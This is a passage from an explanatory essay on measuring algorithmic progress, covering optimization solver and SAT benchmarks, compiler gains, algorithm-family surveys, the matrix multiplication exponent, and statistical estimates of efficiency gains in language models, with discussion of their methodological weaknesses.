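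This rate of improvement didn't last. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard linear-programming algorithms had seen essentially no improvement since 2004. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured a ninefold gain from algorithms over about twenty years, or about 12% a year, compared with 66% a year in Bixby's period. The studies used different test problems, so the comparison is rough, but anyone who had extended the trend in 2004 would have overestimated later progress by a large factor. People had made the opposite mistake in the 1980s. After almost forty years of work on the simplex algorithm, the main method for linear programs, they generally felt that little improvement was left to find.

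### Problems that the old program can't solve

Integer programming is linear programming in which some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of factories to open. A solver usually starts by solving the problem without that requirement. If the best plan then includes 3.5 trucks, the solver splits the problem into one branch with at most 3 trucks and another with at least 4, and repeats the process within each branch. The number of branches can become enormous, so the most valuable improvements are ways to avoid creating or exploring them.

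In 2007 Bixby ran twelve releases of CPLEX, dating from 1991 to 2007, on 1,892 integer programs from business and research, using identical machines. He averaged the speed-up from each release to the next and multiplied the averages, which gave a total gain of more than 29,000-fold. But Koch and colleagues also cite a study in which Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 releases directly and found an average speed-up of 68-fold. The two methods' results differ by a factor of more than 400 for the same pair of releases.

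The time limit probably explains most of this. In Lodi's study, each run had 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours, and the 1991 release solved 15% of the models in that time, compared with 67% for the 2007 release. A direct comparison treats a failed run as if it had finished at the limit, although it might have needed centuries, so the old program looks much too fast. Bixby used the same limit but compared consecutive releases, which differ less, so the limit hides less of the difference between them. But each of his comparisons covers only the models that at least one of the two releases could solve, and this set changes from one pair to the next, so the figure of 29,000 is not the speed-up on any fixed set of problems.

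Hernandez and Brown note that Gurobi's chief executive, who designed the solver benchmark they cite and analysed the results, had a commercial incentive to show a lot of progress. They also note that time limits make the older solvers look better than they are, which makes the estimate of progress conservative.

Koch and colleagues tried to avoid the difficulty by reporting two results separately. They collected solvers from around 2001 and around 2020, ran them on the same modern computer, and kept the best time from each generation for each problem. Of 339 integer programs, both generations could solve 105 within a day, and the new solvers were about 50 times faster on these. The old software ran about 20 times faster on new machines than on old ones, so the combined speedup from software and hardware was about 1,000 times.

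They then looked at a standard benchmark set of 240 problems. None of the old solvers could solve 149 of them within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers typically took 104 seconds. To show how much a single combined figure would depend on the treatment of failures, Koch and colleagues calculated it in several ways:

| How an unsolved problem counts | One-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
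|---|---|---|
| As the time limit | 37 | 335 |
| As 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| As 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

The programs, problems and computer are the same throughout the table. Someone who wanted a speed-up of 8,000 could get it by choosing the scoring rule. The undefined ratio appears again here, even in a field with exact answers, surviving software and decades of careful benchmarking.

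Koch and colleagues' results also bear on whether progress in ideas differs in kind from progress in hardware. Only 14 problems took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours, so a machine twelve times faster would have brought just 14 more problems within a two-hour limit. Because the number of branches can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, a faster machine can often solve only slightly larger problems, whereas a better algorithm can make most of the branches unnecessary. In principle a fast enough computer could still finish the old calculation, so the difference is one of degree, but it may not be possible to build a computer that fast. For linear programs, a speed-up factor describes progress quite well, because the old solvers, given enough time and memory, eventually solved every linear program in the test set that the new ones could.

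The choice of problems introduces errors in both directions. Problems tend to enter the benchmark collections because somebody found them hard, which leaves more room for improvement. Companies also tune their solvers to the public benchmarks, which gives newer programs an advantage on them. But people rarely write models that no current solver can handle, so the collections leave out many uses that better solvers would make possible. Luu made the same point about tasks that programmers never attempt.

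### When an idea counts

Reruns measure progress by a program's release date, which can be decades after somebody had the idea. The largest step in Bixby's integer-programming series, a gain of more than tenfold, came in 1998, when the makers of CPLEX began systematically adding some thirty years of published theory that commercial solvers had mostly ignored. Much of it concerned cutting planes, extra constraints that rule out fractional plans without ruling out any whole-number plan. Cutting planes go back to the 1950s, and researchers in the 1980s had modified commercial programs and shown that the method worked on real problems. The second-largest step, a gain of nearly 5.5-fold, came in 1994, when a version of the simplex algorithm proposed in 1954 matured.

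Charting the gains by release date makes 1998 look like a breakthrough, but charting them by the date of the underlying ideas would spread the same gain over several decades. Which chart is closer to the truth matters for a forecast, because once developers have used up the backlog of existing ideas, they depend on new theory. In this case, Bixby measured a further 16-fold gain in the Gurobi releases from 2009 to 2012.

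Credit is even harder to assign than dates. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a new method for linear programs, and AT&T built a product on it that largely failed. But the paper revived interest in the subject, and the rival simplex programs improved a great deal as a result. A rerun measures a whole program, so it can't show how much of the 3,300-fold gain came from Karmarkar's work. Koch and colleagues didn't try to divide their factor of 50 among individual ideas either. Sometimes one improvement makes another more effective, and sometimes switching one off makes little difference because the others compensate.

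### Hardware and algorithms that need each other

The formula at the start measures hardware progress by how much a new computer speeds up the old program. It could equally well use the new program, and the result might be different. Finding out requires getting new software to run on old machines, which is difficult.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this for the satisfiability problem, usually called SAT. The input is a logical formula, and the program has to decide whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes the whole formula true. Fichte and colleagues set up a contest between new solvers on a 1999 computer and old solvers on a 2019 computer. Each team had three solvers, with 200 formulas to try and 15 minutes for each. They ran the other two combinations as well. The average numbers solved were:

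| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers (1996–2003) | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers (2016–2019) | 94 | 191 |

The new solvers on the old computer won by 94 to 80. The two teams tied at 124 if each gets credit for every formula that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

The table also shows that the two gains are hard to separate, because whichever we upgrade second, the machine or the software, gets most of the credit. The newer computer let the old solvers solve 27 more formulas and the new ones 97 more. The true difference is probably larger, since a solver that already solves 191 out of 200 has little room to improve.

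Individual solvers varied even more in how much they gained from the new computer. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 formulas on the old computer and 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, which had won a 2019 competition, solved the most formulas on the new computer, 195, but only 77 on the old one, fewer than either of the other two solvers on its team. Fichte and colleagues suspected that its makers had tuned it to modern hardware.

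Fichte and colleagues excluded solvers that use many processors at once from the contest, because the old computer lacked the processors to run them. They chose test formulas that the old solvers had some chance of solving, and they limited memory to what a computer of about 2002 would have had. They wrote that searching for twenty-year-old source code felt like "digging through a burnt library", and one well-known old solver no longer ran at all.

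The same comparison shows a wider gap in integer programming. Bixby estimated in 2015 that a 1991 computer with the latest solver would outperform a 2015 computer with a 1991 solver by a factor of about 400. But nobody can run that comparison for methods that need the new machine. Koch and colleagues let the 2020 solvers use up to eight processor cores whenever this helped, while most of the old solvers could use only one. Part of the factor of 50 they attribute to algorithms therefore comes from the extra cores, which solvers could not use without being redesigned.

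Graphics processors are a more recent case. According to Koch and colleagues, none of the leading solvers used them as of 2020, because these chips suit dense blocks of numbers and the data in most optimization problems are largely zeros. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites their growing use in linear programming as a source of continuing progress. A method designed for thousands of small processors might show no gain on a computer from 2001. The idea would still have value, but it would not deserve all the credit for the gain on a new chip.

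### Compilers and the programmer's time

Some software has improved much more slowly. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed, half as a provocation, that advances in compilers double computing power every 18 years. *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* reproduces his argument. Most compilers can turn off the optimizations that try to make the translated program faster. Proebsting assumed that turning them on makes a typical program about four times faster, and that researchers had been working on them for about 36 years. A factor of four is two doublings, so each took 18 years. That is about 4% a year, when hardware was improving by about 60% a year.

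*On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) replaced the assumed factor of four with measurements. Optimization sped up a set of standard programs that work mainly with whole numbers by an average factor of 3.3, and scientific programs, which do more arithmetic with fractions, by 8.1. Counting from 1955, Scott put the annual improvement at 2.8% and 4.9%, respectively.

Scott used a modern compiler with its optimizations switched off as a stand-in for a compiler from 1955, so this only approximates a comparison of old and new. Even with optimizations off, the compiler improved the code somewhat, which makes progress look smaller. For the scientific programs, the unoptimized versions came from a different compiler, so the factor of 8.1 may partly reflect differences between the two compilers. Neither problem could plausibly account for the gap between 5% and 60%.

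A later retest, *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), did use an old compiler. This programmer's blog post compares the 2010 and 2020 versions of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, on a library for processing three-dimensional shapes. The newer version took twice as long to compile the library. The resulting code usually ran 10% to 20% faster, though a few routines became slightly slower. At that rate, the speed of compiled code would take about 50 years to double. The programmer called the test unscientific. It took one evening and covered one library, which its author had already tuned by hand, leaving a compiler little to improve.

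Proebsting suggested that researchers might do better to work on programmers' productivity. Scott also cites Bill Pugh's reply that optimization already improves productivity to some extent, because it lets people write in convenient high-level terms without making their programs slow. A comparison of running times doesn't measure this benefit of compilers.

Yannis' law, an attempt to measure productivity directly, is the claim that programmers' productivity doubles every six years. The example is a small indexing program that took a good programmer a week or two in 1972 and that the law's author estimated should take an hour or two in 2003. That is a 40-fold gain in 31 years, or about 12.5% a year. The gain over a decade is a factor of about 3.2, well short of the tenfold gain that Brooks thought no single tool would bring. Nobody timed matched programmers on the task, and a small, famous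 exercise is a generous test because later programmers have ready-made parts for it. Still, progress in programming tools over those decades looks about three times as fast when measured in programmers' hours as when measured in computer running time.

Official price statistics have a similar problem. To measure how fast computers are getting cheaper, statisticians have to adjust for improvements from one year's models to the next. For hardware they can use a hedonic index, which estimates how much buyers pay for features such as extra speed and memory and removes that amount from the price. If a new computer costs the same as the old one but has features that would have added 25% to the old one's price, the index falls by a fifth. Software has few features that statisticians can count this way. They can follow the price of a packaged program from one version to the next, but a program that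 a company writes for its own use has no price at all. The US national accounts have traditionally estimated the price of such software largely from the cost of making it, above all programmers' pay. If programmers become twice as productive and their pay stays the same, the price recorded by this method doesn't fall. Part of the difference between hardware and software in these statistics therefore comes from how their prices are measured.

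### Broader samples

Optimization solvers and compilers are well-documented cases, but they may not be typical. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at several fields, including SAT, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation and machine learning. She found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, a similarity that puzzled Hanson. Most of the algorithmic gains came in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over the years.

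Algorithmic progress looks smooth partly because of averaging. Hernandez and Brown make this point about linear programming, where the published figure combines many problems of different difficulty. Progress on any single problem can be more abrupt. Koch and colleagues describe a linear program with 29 million variables that nobody could solve when it appeared in January 2008. In 2009 a solver finished it in 139 days, and about a decade later newer software on a much larger machine took 16.5 hours. They called the first solution "infinite progress in the first year" and the later improvement a 200-fold speed-up in ten years.

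Grace's survey also shows how quickly a sample can become out of date. The research group AI Impacts summarized machine learning as a field with steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, but cautioned that the findings dated from 2013 and that progress had since been faster. A forecaster who relied on the original survey would have been pessimistic about machine learning, the field that was about to change most.

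The largest sample comes from *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), which draws on 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. It groups algorithms into 113 families, each containing the known methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. Around half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enough to transform what people could use them for. The families that did improve typically kept pace with hardware or outpaced it, at least on problems of moderate size. Algorithm Wiki's *Improvement Rankings*, from the same project, concludes that a few case studies are unlikely to represent the whole field. The famous examples come almost entirely from the half that improved, and an average rate of improvement would misdescribe a field in which the other half barely changed.

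An algorithm family can stop improving because nobody has had a better idea or because no better method exists. Sorting a list of n items by comparing them needs on the order of n log n comparisons, and methods that achieve this are as old as electronic computers. Further research can still improve the details, but not how the number of comparisons grows with the length of the list.

### Gains that grow with the problem

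Sherry and Thompson could cover so many families because they used formulas for how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, instead of running the programs. One family of algorithms finds the unbroken stretch with the largest sum in a list of n numbers, some of them negative. Adding up every possible stretch separately takes on the order of n³ steps. A cleverer method reads through the list once and takes on the order of n. The gain is about n², which is 10,000 for a list of a hundred numbers and a trillion for a list of a million, so no single number measures the size of the idea.

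In MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, Thompson says that algorithms become substantially more important than hardware as problems grow to billions or trillions of data points. This is because, ignoring effects such as running out of memory, doubling a computer's speed gives the same twofold speedup on a list of any length, while an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly saves more as the list gets longer. Anyone comparing rates of progress therefore has to choose a problem size first. Improvements to neural networks raise a similar question about scale.

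Matrix multiplication shows what these formulas leave out. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on larger matrices, because one can cut each matrix into four blocks, treat each block as a single entry, and repeat the method to multiply the blocks. Each doubling of n therefore multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, so the work grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about n^2.81. Decades of further research lowered the exponent to about 2.37.

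In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and outside researchers have since proved that result again. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a smaller exponent, as Andreas Maier (2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The November paper comes with a formal version of the exponent result in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. For n = 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, the numbers of operations are:

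- n³ = 10¹²
- n^2.37 ≈ 3 × 10⁹
- n^2.25 = 10⁹

At this size, decades of research up to 2026 saved a factor of about 330, and the last step saves a factor of about 3. At n = 1,000,000, the last step would save a factor of about 5.

Constant factors can cancel all of these gains. A method that takes 1,000 × n^2.25 operations beats the schoolbook method only when n^0.75 is greater than 1,000, so n must be above 10,000. With a constant of a million, n would have to exceed 100 million. This is why programmers have never used most of the methods that brought the exponent down towards 2.37. Rerunning old and new algorithms on tables of ordinary size would show no progress from these methods, while a survey of growth formulas would show a great deal.

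Researchers now know that the exponent cannot be reduced further, which they don't know for most measures of an algorithm. Many had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2, which at n = 10,000 would have left another factor of 10 to gain beyond the 2026 method. The proof of the limit makes no program faster, so a comparison of running times would give it a value of zero. But it lets researchers stop looking for a smaller exponent and look instead for smaller constants, which may still exist.

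## Statistical estimates from published language models

Koch and colleagues could rerun twenty-year-old solvers because no run took longer than a day. Training a leading language model takes months, and companies rarely publish enough detail for others to repeat it. Most estimates of algorithmic progress in language models therefore come from published results. Researchers collect models of different ages and sizes, estimate how much of the improvement comes from size, and attribute the rest to better methods.

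### A scaling law with a date in it

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023 with results on three long-used test collections of text. About 231 of these had all the data the method needs: the model's loss, publication date, number of parameters (its adjustable numbers) and amount of training text.

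The method begins with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and its data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the lowest possible loss. The other letters are constants to fit. More parameters shrink the second term, and more text shrinks the third. Ho and colleagues usually left out E because they couldn't estimate it well from their data.

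They then added the date. If methods improve, a parameter or a page of text does more work each year, so a newer model behaves like an older one that had more of both:

effective N = N × e^(g_N × years)

effective D = D × e^(g_D × years)

Years are counted from a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly rates of improvement. Ho and colleagues put effective parameters and effective data into the scaling law and fitted all the constants at once. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two rates. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8.

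The data don't directly measure how good the algorithms were. Anything that makes a 2022 model better than a 2018 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text raises g_N or g_D.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of such an equation. They tested each by leaving out one language model, fitting the equation to the rest, and checking how well it predicted the missing result. Their preferred version accounted for about 91% of the variation in the results left out of the fitting. It implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved every 8.4 months, which people usually round to 8. Halving every 8 months is a 2.8-fold gain a year, compared with 1.4-fold for Moore's law.

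Extending the trend over 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while training compute grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues warned that they had not observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They also divided the improvement between scale and algorithms using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. This avoids the ordering problem in the satisfiability contest. Between pairs of well-known models, 60% to 95% of the improvement came from scale and 5% to 40% from algorithms.

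### From months to yearly rates

Intervals given in months make the estimate look more certain than it is. The yearly gain is 2^(12 / months), so when the number of months is small, a slight change in it changes the yearly gain a lot. The study exists in two versions, the original of March 2024 and Ho and colleagues' later conference version, and people quote different intervals depending on which they read.

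| Version and equations used | Halving time in months | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024, preferred equation | 5 to 14 | 5.3 to 1.8 |
| March 2024, ten best equations pooled | 1.5 to 17.6 | 256 to 1.6 |
| Conference version, preferred equation | 3.3 to 11.3 | 12 to 2.1 |
| Conference version, all equations pooled | 2 to 22 | 64 to 1.5 |

The abstract of the March version gives 5 to 14 months, and the abstract of the conference version gives 2 to 22. Ho has since explained the wider interval by updated data. But the two abstracts also seem to report different things, since the first range belongs to one equation and the second matches the pooled result. Much of the added width therefore reflects doubt about which equation is right, and the March version already contained that doubt in its pooled figure. (The conference abstract calls its range a 90% interval, while the text gives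 nearly the same range, 1.7 to 22.5 months, as a 95% interval.)

Estimates for hardware differ far less. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of compute per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate was about 1.3-fold. The interval around Epoch AI's current hardware trend is 36% to 66% a year, so the highest yearly growth factor is only 1.2 times the lowest. For algorithms, the interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, and the highest yearly factor is more than 40 times the lowest. Over a decade, halving every 22 months would give a 44-fold gain, and halving every 2 months would give a gain of about 10¹⁸. Ho and colleagues said they were sceptical of the fast end.

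### Why the date is a poor stand-in for algorithms

The interval is wide partly because new methods and larger models arrived together. If nearly every later model is also bigger, many ways of dividing the improvement between size and date fit the data about equally well. When Ho and colleagues restricted the sample to models that weren't Transformers, the central estimate barely moved, at 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that methods got worse, so they couldn't rule out zero progress on that half of the data.

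Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a problem that more observations of the same kind wouldn't fix. The equation treats all developers in a given year as having equally good algorithms, but some have better ones, and a developer can test its methods in small trials before deciding how much to spend on a large run. If the developers with the best methods also use the most training data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates progress. If they use less data because they can beat their rivals without it, the fit overestimates progress.

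Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and dataset sizes. With a true rate of 45% a year, the estimated rate was 16.5% in one case and 93% in the other, though these estimates depend heavily on how much the simulated developers differ.

Ho and colleagues may have overestimated the rate of progress. They estimated the exponent β at about 0.04, but it is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithms fixed. The rate of progress is the effect of time divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the growth rate nine times too large. If that applied to the whole estimate, the 2.8-fold yearly gain would shrink to about 12% a year. Whitfill called this a first pass, since the studies differ in many other ways, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their sample. In the 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho nevertheless called the objection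 "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) gave each developer its own term in the equation rather than assuming that all developers are equal. They analyzed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Between the earliest group of models and the latest, progress shared by all developers was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Measured between the midpoints of the two groups' release periods, that is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the older estimate.

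Efficiency also varies widely within a single year. Among models from the same developer, after allowing for date and compute, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. That gap equals about three years of shared progress. Between developers, Microsoft's models came out about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's came out only 2.3 times as efficient. Microsoft's learning algorithms are unlikely to have been 26 times better than DeepSeek's. The gap may have more to do with data, since Ho mentions Microsoft's small Phi models as a good example of the use of synthetic data (training text that other models write).

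### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Ho and colleagues needed old text collections because most benchmarks can only separate models within a limited range of ability. Older models score near zero on tests hard enough to separate today's models, which get nearly full marks on the tests that suited older ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and others at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, addresses this by linking tests through models that were evaluated on more than one of them. The ECI uses the same method with different units.

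The method gives each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. The slope is high when the questions are all about equally hard, so that scores shoot up once models reach that level. Examiners use similar equations to compare pupils who sat different papers.

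The team fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The data determine only differences in capability, so the team had to choose a zero and a unit. They took WinoGrande, an old test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI has since reported that the ECI rose faster from the first reasoning models onwards.

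A single number can't describe every model well. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. But the scale covers a much longer period than any one test, so researchers can use it to estimate algorithmic progress from abilities closer to what people use models for.

The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × log F + b

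Here k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. To find k, the team compared models within families that share a recipe but differ in size, so that a change of methods couldn't be mistaken for an effect of scale. They then calculated b for the other models and measured how fast it rose at the frontier. With an average k of 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, efficiency grows by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

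This approach avoids much of the confusion between date and size, but its estimates depend heavily on k. Halving k would square the gain even if b rose at the same rate, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The team had only three suitable families, all from Meta's Llama series and with four models each. Their estimated yearly gains were 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold, in that order. Including the uncertainty for each family, the range was from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold. The team was suspicious of the third family but had no good reason to exclude it. They also assumed that the gain is the same at every scale, which they didn't have the data to test.

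The Rosetta Stone estimate and the one by Mertens and colleagues differ considerably in how they explain progress at the frontier. In the Rosetta Stone estimate, b rises by 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the total improvement of 0.55. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The difference may be partly because their last top model was GPT-4.5, which was unusually large, while the Rosetta Stone data include later reasoning models that did better with less training compute.

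### What it costs to get the same score

Many developers don't publish their training compute, so others often have to guess it, but anyone can look up the price of using a model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied each model's price per token (a short piece of text) by the number of tokens it used, because a reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive per answer. They estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell.

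Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the cost of reaching a given score fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of this fall comes from competition between sellers and from cheaper chips. To reduce the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so sellers have little room for a large mark-up. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, this lowered the estimated yearly fall in cost from 5.3-fold to 4.6-fold. Dividing by the fall in hardware costs left a 3.2-fold yearly gain, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

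The hardware adjustment also depends on a choice, though its effect is small. They assumed that hardware costs fall 30% a year, which means dividing by 1.43. The Epoch AI estimate they cite is that performance per dollar rises 30% a year. Dividing by 1.3 to match it would leave a gain of 3.5.

The choice of models matters far more. When the calculation includes all the open-weight models instead of only the best value ones, it gives a central estimate of 0.85, meaning that efficiency got slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were prioritizing other things, such as speed or abilities that these benchmarks don't test. The level of performance also matters. Before any adjustment, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. On a software engineering benchmark with few data points, the interval was wide enough to include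 no progress.

The 3.2 is close to Ho and colleagues' 2.8, but it measures the cost of running a trained model rather than the cost of training one. A developer can spend more on training a small model to make it cheaper to run, which raises efficiency in running and lowers it in training. Although the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

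### Catching up and moving the frontier

The estimates of the fastest progress measure something narrower, which Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, calls catch-up progress. This is how quickly other developers can match a level of ability using less training compute than the developer who first reached it. Progress at the frontier is how much further the best models would advance with better methods, for a given growth in compute. Catch-up is easier to measure because the original model and the one that matches it both exist, whereas measuring progress at the frontier requires estimating what old methods would have achieved at a scale that nobody tried with them.

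Scher picked a series of levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median slope across levels was a 16-fold reduction in compute per year, and an average weighted by Scher's judgment of the levels was 57-fold. Scher's overall estimate, which also took other studies into account, was 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

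Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show that such rates aren't only a product of line-fitting. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used roughly a tenth of the training compute, and scored higher on tests. At that pace, the yearly gain would be about 40-fold. But the newer model costs more to use despite being smaller, because it writes many more tokens before it answers. Scher's method doesn't count this added cost, which offsets some of the saving in training.

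Individual lines are very sensitive to the data, and their slopes range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest begins with xAI's Grok 3, whose level Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with far less estimated compute. It is implausible that algorithms improved tenfold in that week, though Scher found that the slope stays very steep without Grok 3. Another line rests on three models, and leaving out one of them can change its slope to anything between 1.15-fold and ten million-fold. The method also selects the model with the lowest estimated compute at each point, so it tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. An early version gave about 200-fold because the compute figures for a few models were wrong.

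A commenter argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model were responsible for the result, since their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter still thought the figure was too high as a measure of catch-up progress, because developers are more likely to have trained later models for the benchmarks and because reasoning models shift compute from training to use.

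Developers who are catching up can make faster efficiency gains than those at the frontier because they know the goal is possible and can learn from the model that reached it first. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Rosetta Stone paper excludes distilled models where they could be identified. Scher includes them because a company trying to match an existing model can usually use that model. Both choices are reasonable because the two estimates address different questions. A frontier developer has no stronger model to learn from, so a 20-fold yearly gain from catching up doesn't mean that a frontier developer could make its best model 20 times more efficient in a year.

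People who use the figures often lose this distinction. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could restrain advanced AI, combines Ho and colleagues' estimate with Scher's into a single range of 3- to 60-fold a year. A high catch-up rate is the relevant danger for that analysis, because it concerns people training dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters, but the same rate would be far too high for a forecast of how fast the best models will improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for its range of 2- to 6-fold, which matches the narrower interval from Ho and colleagues' March version. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates, giving half the weight to inference prices and a sixth to each of the other three.

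### What is left over

All of these estimates are residuals. Economists measure productivity in a similar way, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out. They take the growth of output, subtract what extra labour and capital can explain, and call the remainder technical progress. Suppose language models improve as much as they would have with 15 times the compute, but developers used only 5 times as much. The residual is a factor of 3. If cleaner training text accounts for a factor of 1.5 and distillation for another 1.5, better algorithms account for at most the remaining factor of 1.33.

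Nobody has measured these factors separately across the published models. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell better data from better use of the same data. In their fits, most of the gain usually came from data efficiency, but Ho later said that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of it to parameter efficiency while the total stayed fairly stable.

Distillation can appear to save a great deal of training compute because researchers usually count only the smaller model's training. Ho's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, for 3% of the training compute, though anyone who had to train BERT first would have saved nothing.

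The residual also includes gains from training aimed at particular tests. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a mathematics benchmark, the shared gain was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the spread between models from the same developer was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. Such training may make a model truly better at mathematics, but the gain is weak evidence of how efficiently the model learns everything else.

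Engineering improvements are harder to classify. If programmers keep a company's chips busy for more of the time, training gets cheaper but uses the same number of operations, so the gain appears in an estimate based on prices but not in one based on training compute. Careful tuning of a training run lowers both the cost and the number of operations.

### Byrnes's objection and the estimators' answer

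Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, begins with three figures that seem to support one another: the 8-month halving time, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the threefold figure from *The Price of Progress*. Byrnes argues that they agree by coincidence and describe three different processes. Byrnes thinks people usually use "algorithmic progress" to mean better learning algorithms, such as new network designs and new ways of adjusting a model's numbers. Byrnes also thinks that these, excluding the Transformer and the tuning of its settings, have probably given less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, which is no faster than hardware has improved.

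Byrnes attributes most of the 8-month figure to a couple of old ideas whose benefit grows with scale, an explanation that retraining experiments can test. Amodei's figure may count some gains twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed. The company buys more chips, and communication between them lowers this to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. They have made training 1.5 times more efficient, but an analyst who has already counted the new chips at full value should not count this gain again. Figures from one of Byrnes's commenters fit this account. Large training runs reached about 30% of peak speed in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in 2022 to 2025, so most of the work on chip efficiency went into keeping up with larger clusters.

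Byrnes attributes falling prices mainly to distillation. A commenter objected that inventing distillation should bring a single jump, after which small models would improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes answered that if someone distils an older large model into one with 100 billion parameters, and someone later distils a newer, better model into one with 40 billion, the two small models might perform equally well. The price of that performance would then fall even though the technique hadn't changed. If this is right, the price of old abilities keeps falling only as long as somebody keeps training better large models, which has mostly required more compute.

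The line between data and algorithms is open to dispute. The same commenter pointed out that AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, produced all its training data with an algorithm, and most people would call that algorithmic progress. Synthetic data for language models is similar. Knowing which text to train on also counts as conceptual progress in the broader sense. Byrnes's narrower definition matters for extrapolating the trend, because developing better learning algorithms and buying expert-written examples have different limits. Byrnes's tenfold figure is also a guess, and he admits he has no experience training language models.

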